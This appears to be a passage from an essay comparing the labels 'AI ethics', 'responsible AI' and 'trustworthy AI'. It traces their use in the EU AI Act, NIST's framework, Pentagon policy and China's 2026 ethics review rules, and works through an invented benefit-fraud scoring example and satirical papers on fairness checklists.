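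This is a convincing defence of the word "trustworthy", because "reliable AI" would be a poor name for requirements that include fairness and redress. It does not resolve Bryson's concern about accountability, which only rules about who must answer for a system can address. Freiman does not defend the phrase, but expects it to survive because policymakers and companies already use it widely.

### From guidelines to law

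In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission proposed an "ecosystem of trust", meaning a legal framework for risky AI, and an "ecosystem of excellence" for research and investment. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another member of the group, responded two months later in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background. They welcomed the Commission's decision to keep "trustworthiness" and its plan to check AI before sale. But they thought that the document no longer contained substantive ethics, and that its split between high and low risk was crude and would let harmful systems through. The Commission ignored the group's proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics.

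They also complained that the Commission had published the White Paper without direct input from the group and without waiting for its final results, and they concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". The Commission, however, lists the White Paper among the initiatives that drew on the group's recommendations, and credits the group with the concept of trustworthiness that guided its legislation. Both accounts can be true, because the Commission kept the group's vocabulary and much of its list but made the political decisions itself.

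The AI Act of 2024 made trustworthy AI an aim of EU law. One purpose of the Act, under Article 1, is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" (quoted in *Beyond Trustworthy AI*). Uptake was also the expert group's commercial goal in 2018. Recital 27, in the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to the 2019 guidelines and describes their seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles".

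The Act's duties depend on risk. It bans a few practices and allows high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses people for credit, only under strict conditions. For some other systems, including chatbots, the duties are mainly to inform people, and most AI is subject to few or no new duties. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have their own rules. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. Much of the group's list therefore became binding for high-risk systems. The Act mostly leaves environmental sustainability to voluntary codes of conduct.

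Some of Metzinger's red lines also came back in the Act, with exceptions:

- **Scoring citizens:** Article 5 bans scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics when this leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting.
- **Facial recognition:** Article 5 bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.
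- **AI in disguise:** providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
- **Autonomous weapons:** the Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes.

Article 5 also bans, for example, AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, emotion recognition at work and in schools.

This history is evidence against the stronger ethics-washing charge, that the guidelines were a substitute for law. In June 2019 the same group, with the same industry members, asked the EU to consider binding rules for AI with a significant effect on people's lives, including mandatory traceability and checks in advance. The Commission proposed the Act less than two years later. The weaker charge, that the guidelines delayed legislation, has some support, because Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing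 legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) refer to a political agreement on the package in May 2026. They advise manufacturers to find out early whether a system counts as high-risk, because this affects their access to the market. The classification can depend, for instance, on whether the system only assists a worker or controls something critical to safety.

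### Does acceptable risk amount to trust?

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that the Act treats AI as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. They call this a "simplistic conceptualization of trust" and think the EU is overselling what the law can do. They base the criticism on a review of research into trust in institutions and in AI used by public bodies.

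Suppose a welfare office uses fraud-detection software that meets every legal requirement. Regulators may judge the remaining risk acceptable, but a claimant whom the office has treated badly before has little reason to trust its software. People may also trust a popular system that would fail those requirements. In the 2022 version of their paper, Laux and colleagues warn of such mismatches between people's trust and the trustworthiness of the AI in use.

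Lawmakers could reply that they focus on acceptable risk because a law can control risks but cannot make people trust anything. That is a good defence of the rules, but not of the promise in Article 1 to increase uptake, which depends on how people react. Solaiman (2025), in *The European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act and trust*, records a similar criticism in healthcare, where trust depends on relationships between patients, doctors and regulators that an assessment of the software's risks may miss.

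### NIST and properties that engineers can test

The US government was already using "trustworthy" before the EU guidelines came out. In February 2019 President Trump ordered NIST to plan technical standards for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy" AI. The law of 2020 then required NIST to define aspects of trustworthiness, and it put ethics on the list next to explainability, safety, privacy, fairness and others. NIST's framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

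- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

Ethics is not a separate characteristic in the framework, although Congress had named it. NIST decided how to divide "trustworthy" into characteristics, though it did not need to choose the word itself. A measurement agency has good reason to prefer properties that engineers can test. Engineers can measure how often a system makes errors, how it performs under attack, or how its error rates differ between groups, but not whether it is ethical. NIST still recognises that people disagree about fairness, that the characteristics can conflict, and that humans must judge which measures to use and what result is good enough.

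The framework organises the work into four functions. For example, a bank with loan software would *govern* by setting policies and deciding who is responsible for the software, and *map* by working out whom it could harm and how. The bank would *measure* by testing the software for errors and bias, then *manage* by fixing, limiting or withdrawing it.

NIST's framework also uses the term "responsible AI", which refers to practices that help people align their decisions about a system with its intended aim and values, with an emphasis on human needs, social responsibility and sustainability. Trustworthiness mainly describes the system itself. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis et al., 2023) describes a taxonomy by the researcher Jessica Newman that combines the two. The taxonomy adds an eighth characteristic, "responsible practice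 and use", to NIST's list and breaks the eight down into 150 properties.

US politics has since affected this vocabulary. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent new instructions to outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

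In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This would affect passages such as the one on building a diverse workforce to manage AI risks. The plan did not call for dropping "trustworthy", and the seven characteristics don't include any of those three subjects by name.

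## What do the new labels bring forward, and what do they leave out?

"Responsible AI" draws attention to how an organisation works, and "trustworthy AI" to a system's properties. Both make it easier to check whether people have done what they promised. They can also draw attention away from whether a system should be built at all, a question that "AI ethics" keeps open, at least in its academic sense. The table compares the labels as people typically use them, although published definitions overlap.

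| | AI ethics | Responsible AI | Trustworthy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What do people judge?** | The purpose and effects of a system | How an organisation develops and uses AI | Mainly the properties of a system |
| **Who judges?** | Anyone with an argument, including the public | The organisation's own managers and reviewers | Developers, and for some systems regulators or outside assessors |
| **What counts as passing?** | No fixed standard; the reasons must survive criticism | The team followed the rules and a named person approved | The system meets the listed requirements |
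| **Can the answer be "do not build this"?** | Yes, but the answer binds nobody by itself | Yes, if reviewers have the power to refuse | Yes, if a law bans the use or the developer decides to stop; the more usual answer is to improve the system |

### An invented example: scoring claimants for fraud

In a fictitious example, a benefits office uses software to score claimants for fraud. The claimants fall into two groups, A and B, each with 9,800 honest people. The software wrongly flags 2% of the honest people in each group, or 196 per group and 392 in all. One common fairness test compares these error rates, and the software passes because they are equal.

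Someone with a trustworthiness checklist would next ask what else to measure. Suppose each group also has 200 people who commit fraud, and the software catches 150 of them in group A but only 100 in group B. The office flags 346 people in group A, of whom 57% are honest, and 296 in group B, of whom 66% are honest. A flag is more likely to be wrong in group B, so the software fails a second fairness test that is as reasonable as the first. Someone using the checklist would also ask whether the office can explain a flag to the claimant, whether staff can overrule the software, and how people can appeal.

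Responsible AI reviewers would look at the office itself and ask who approved the software, who answers for the 392 mistakes, and what happens to people after they are flagged but before they are investigated. If the office stops payments as soon as someone is flagged, an honest family may miss its rent. The reviewers might insist that a caseworker check every flag first, and that the office have enough caseworkers to check 642 flags. They could also refuse to approve the software, if the office has given them that power.

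Someone doing AI ethics would start with more basic questions. Is it justified for the software to put 392 honest people under suspicion in order to catch 250 who commit fraud? Why does the office search for fraud, but not for people who receive less than the law entitles them to? They would also consider that equal error rates can do unequal harm, for instance if people in group B have less money to live on while they appeal. The office could conclude that it should abandon the software, or that it should keep it because fraud takes money meant for people in need. If people still disagreed, the office would have to decide what to do anyway.

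Each of these questions can come up under more than one label, and a good reviewer would also ask about claimants' savings. But the checklist and the review usually begin with a system that someone already wants to use, so the form may have no place for staff to record doubts about the system's purpose.

### A monstrous system that passes

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes a similar point through satire. It is a mock research paper about a company that grinds elderly people into food. An algorithm looks for people over 60 with few social ties, and drones collect them. The researchers then try to make the system ethical by applying the principles of fairness, accountability and transparency.

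For fairness, they check how often the algorithm selects people of different races and genders. It selects 44.6% of white men who are not transgender, but only 3.2% of white transgender women. The company's engineers add data on 3,000 more people, and the rates for all groups then lie between 41% and 57%. The rate for the white men is still 44.6%, so the system has become fairer by selecting far more people from the other groups. For accountability, a drone gives each person ten seconds to object, and relatives have 30 days to appeal after the death. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind the decision and the person's score on each.

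Near the end of their paper, Keyes and colleagues imagine critics who complain that it treats moral problems as faults in data and deployment, and ignores whether killing the elderly is wrong in principle. These critics say the problem is sometimes that "they're making people into sausage".

The joke about fairness also applies to ordinary systems. If the benefits office had wrongly flagged 2% of honest people in group A and 1% in group B, it could have passed the first test by wrongly flagging another 98 people in group B. A test that only compares groups does not distinguish this from an improvement.

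The satire is less effective against the longer lists that followed. The EU's expert group required trustworthy AI to be lawful and treated human dignity as absolute, so the mulching system would fail its guidelines. Microsoft's sensitive-use reviewers would stop the system because of the risk of physical injury. Keyes and colleagues also describe their three principles as a prominent "ethical framework". Since a checklist could already be called ethics in 2019, their criticism applies to checklists under any label.

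Keyes and Hutson returned to the joke with three co-authors in *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026). The paper mocks "pluralistic alignment", which means training language models to reflect the values of different communities. In it, the company now offers each community a model that kills the people it likes least, at the rates it prefers. The system passes a benchmark that "does not measure moral correctness; however, it is widely used". In a serious footnote, Hong and colleagues explain that they do not think all such work is evil, but that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough if harmful systems can still get through.

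### The case for the newer labels

A company can still launch a system after people have argued that it is wrong. If the software then flags an honest claimant, that person needs someone to complain to, a record of why they were flagged and someone with the authority to correct the mistake. Responsible AI programmes can name a person responsible for the system and keep the record. Laws on trustworthy AI can require both, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems.

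Documents and tests also help outsiders. If the office has promised to check its error rates every six months, an auditor or journalist can find out whether it did. A promise to "respect human autonomy" gives them much less to check. The managers Hirsch and Turner interviewed also had trouble applying such principles.

The newer vocabulary leaves some room to ask whether a system should be built at all, although critics sometimes argue that it never does. Microsoft's reviews led it to turn down some customers, and the AI Act bans some uses outright. But insiders or lawmakers make these decisions, and a claimant who thinks that nobody should score people for fraud has no formal place in either process to argue it. Claimants can make that argument in public debate about ethics, but they have no power to decide there.

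### How the Pentagon redefined "responsible"

The US Department of Defense, often called the Pentagon after its headquarters, has used both "ethical" and "responsible". In February 2020 it adopted five "AI Ethical Principles", and according to the Department of Defense's *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, it was the first military in the world to do so. The principles were:

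- **Responsible:** staff use judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology, and its data and methods are open to audit.
- **Reliable:** systems have well-defined uses, and the department tests them for those uses.
- **Governable:** staff can switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

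"Responsible" was one of the Department of Defense's five ethical principles for AI. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, used the word as the name for the whole effort. Her memo (Department of Defense, 2021) reaffirmed the five principles and set six "tenets" for carrying them out. These covered governance, troops' trust, the life cycle of AI products, project requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and staff training.

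*Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, still describes responsible AI as the department's approach to implementing its ethical principles. A 2022 plan also presented responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption, much as the EU's expert group had hoped that trust would lead more people to use AI.

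The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued a new AI strategy on 9 January. In a paragraph headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". He ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Usage policies are AI companies' rules against certain uses of their products. Officials had 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to contracts for AI services.

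Three days later, Hegseth defined responsible AI in a speech reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," he said. Responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department.

The new definition partly continues the older principles, because the department always had to obey the law and a truthful model is also more reliable. But it drops the commitment to reduce bias and doesn't mention tracing how a system works or being able to switch it off. The word "responsible", which in 2021 placed conditions on how the department used AI, in 2026 limits what suppliers may forbid the department to do.

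A supplier that resists may be penalized. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic then asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

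Hegseth did not formally withdraw the older commitments. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy does not mention ethical use, but also does not explicitly rescind the department's long-standing preference for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. The article warns that commanders may interpret that preference differently or ignore it. The GAO's report contains both the 2021 and 2026 meanings of "responsible AI".

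The 2021 tenets were weak from the start. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO's review, called them "a memo" and "not a department instruction". The GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project, such as software that identifies targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. These answers only suggest a problem, because the sample was small, most projects had taken at least first steps, and some were at an early stage. The staff shortage is clearer, since by February 2026 the division in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of the ten posts approved in 2023.

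The newer requirements have firmer backing. In October 2026 a senior Pentagon procurement official, John Tenaglia, sent buyers contract templates that require language models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Compliance with the White House orders behind the templates is mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), and vendors must supply documents showing that their models comply. Defenders of "responsible AI" also value standard wording, documents and terms that a buyer can enforce, but these tools can serve whatever values the people in charge write into them.

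### Would "ethics" have resisted better?

The Pentagon's history gives little reason to think that keeping the word "ethics" would have protected more. Its 2020 principles had "ethical" in their title, but Hegseth still dismissed "equitable" in one sentence of a speech. He redefined "responsible" but left "ethics" out. The principles and the tenets both rested on memos, which a later secretary can override with another memo. The 2026 strategy also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. A law would have been harder to remove, whichever word it used.

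The word "ethics" does have an advantage for people who want to object. If "responsible" means truthful, secure and lawful, critics using the department's definition cannot call a lawful use of a truthful, secure model irresponsible, but they can still call it unethical, because few people believe that everything legal is right. The word gives soldiers, suppliers and citizens a way to criticise the new policy that does not depend on the secretary's definition, though it would not have stopped the policy.

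UNESCO kept the word "ethics" in its 2021 recommendation. Under the recommendation, people who choose to use AI should justify that choice as appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim, which would lead the benefits office to ask why it needs fraud scores at all. The recommendation also states that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. But it is not legally binding, so governments that adopted it can ignore it with few consequences.

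China uses the word "ethics" for compulsory procedures. On 3 April 2026, its industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial rules on ethics review for AI research and development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* provides an unofficial translation. Companies, universities and other institutions that develop AI must set up ethics committees. For work that may pose ethical risks, the person in charge must apply to the committee or an outside review centre and submit a plan, a risk assessment and an account of the data and algorithms.

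At least five committee members, with expertise that includes technology, ethics and law, must attend a full review. They consider whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its benefits justify its risks. They also look at fairness, control, transparency, traceability and privacy, which makes much of the review similar to a trustworthiness checklist. Within 30 days, or longer in complex cases, the committee approves the project, asks for changes or rejects it, and it can suspend or end an approved project later. Three kinds of work usually need a second review by experts whom the authorities organise:

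- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making where safety or health is at risk.

Under the Chinese rules, a routine review can conclude that a system should not be built, and that decision binds the project's developers. The NIST framework also asks organisations to decide whether a system should go ahead, but following it is voluntary. In China, though, the review committee usually belongs to the organisation whose project it judges, as in a company's responsible AI programme. The state also has a large say in what counts as ethical. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier draft of the rules as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The translation's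 introduction says that reviewers must confirm that a technology does not endanger lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". A government can therefore define "ethics" according to its own priorities, as Hegseth did with "responsible".

China does not keep the labels separate either. Its science ministry used the label "responsible" for its 2019 principles, and the 2026 rules list "controllable and trustworthy" AI among their ethical principles. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) presents the same ethics rules to English-speaking readers as a framework for trustworthy AI.

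China is also promoting "ethics" abroad. In July 2026 its industry ministry helped guide a plan for governing the ethics of AI internationally (Xinhua, *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*, 2026). At home, the ministry launched a pilot programme for AI ethics reviews in May (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026). In August it was still organising cities to take part (Xinhua, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026), so it is too early to judge how often the committees will reject a project.
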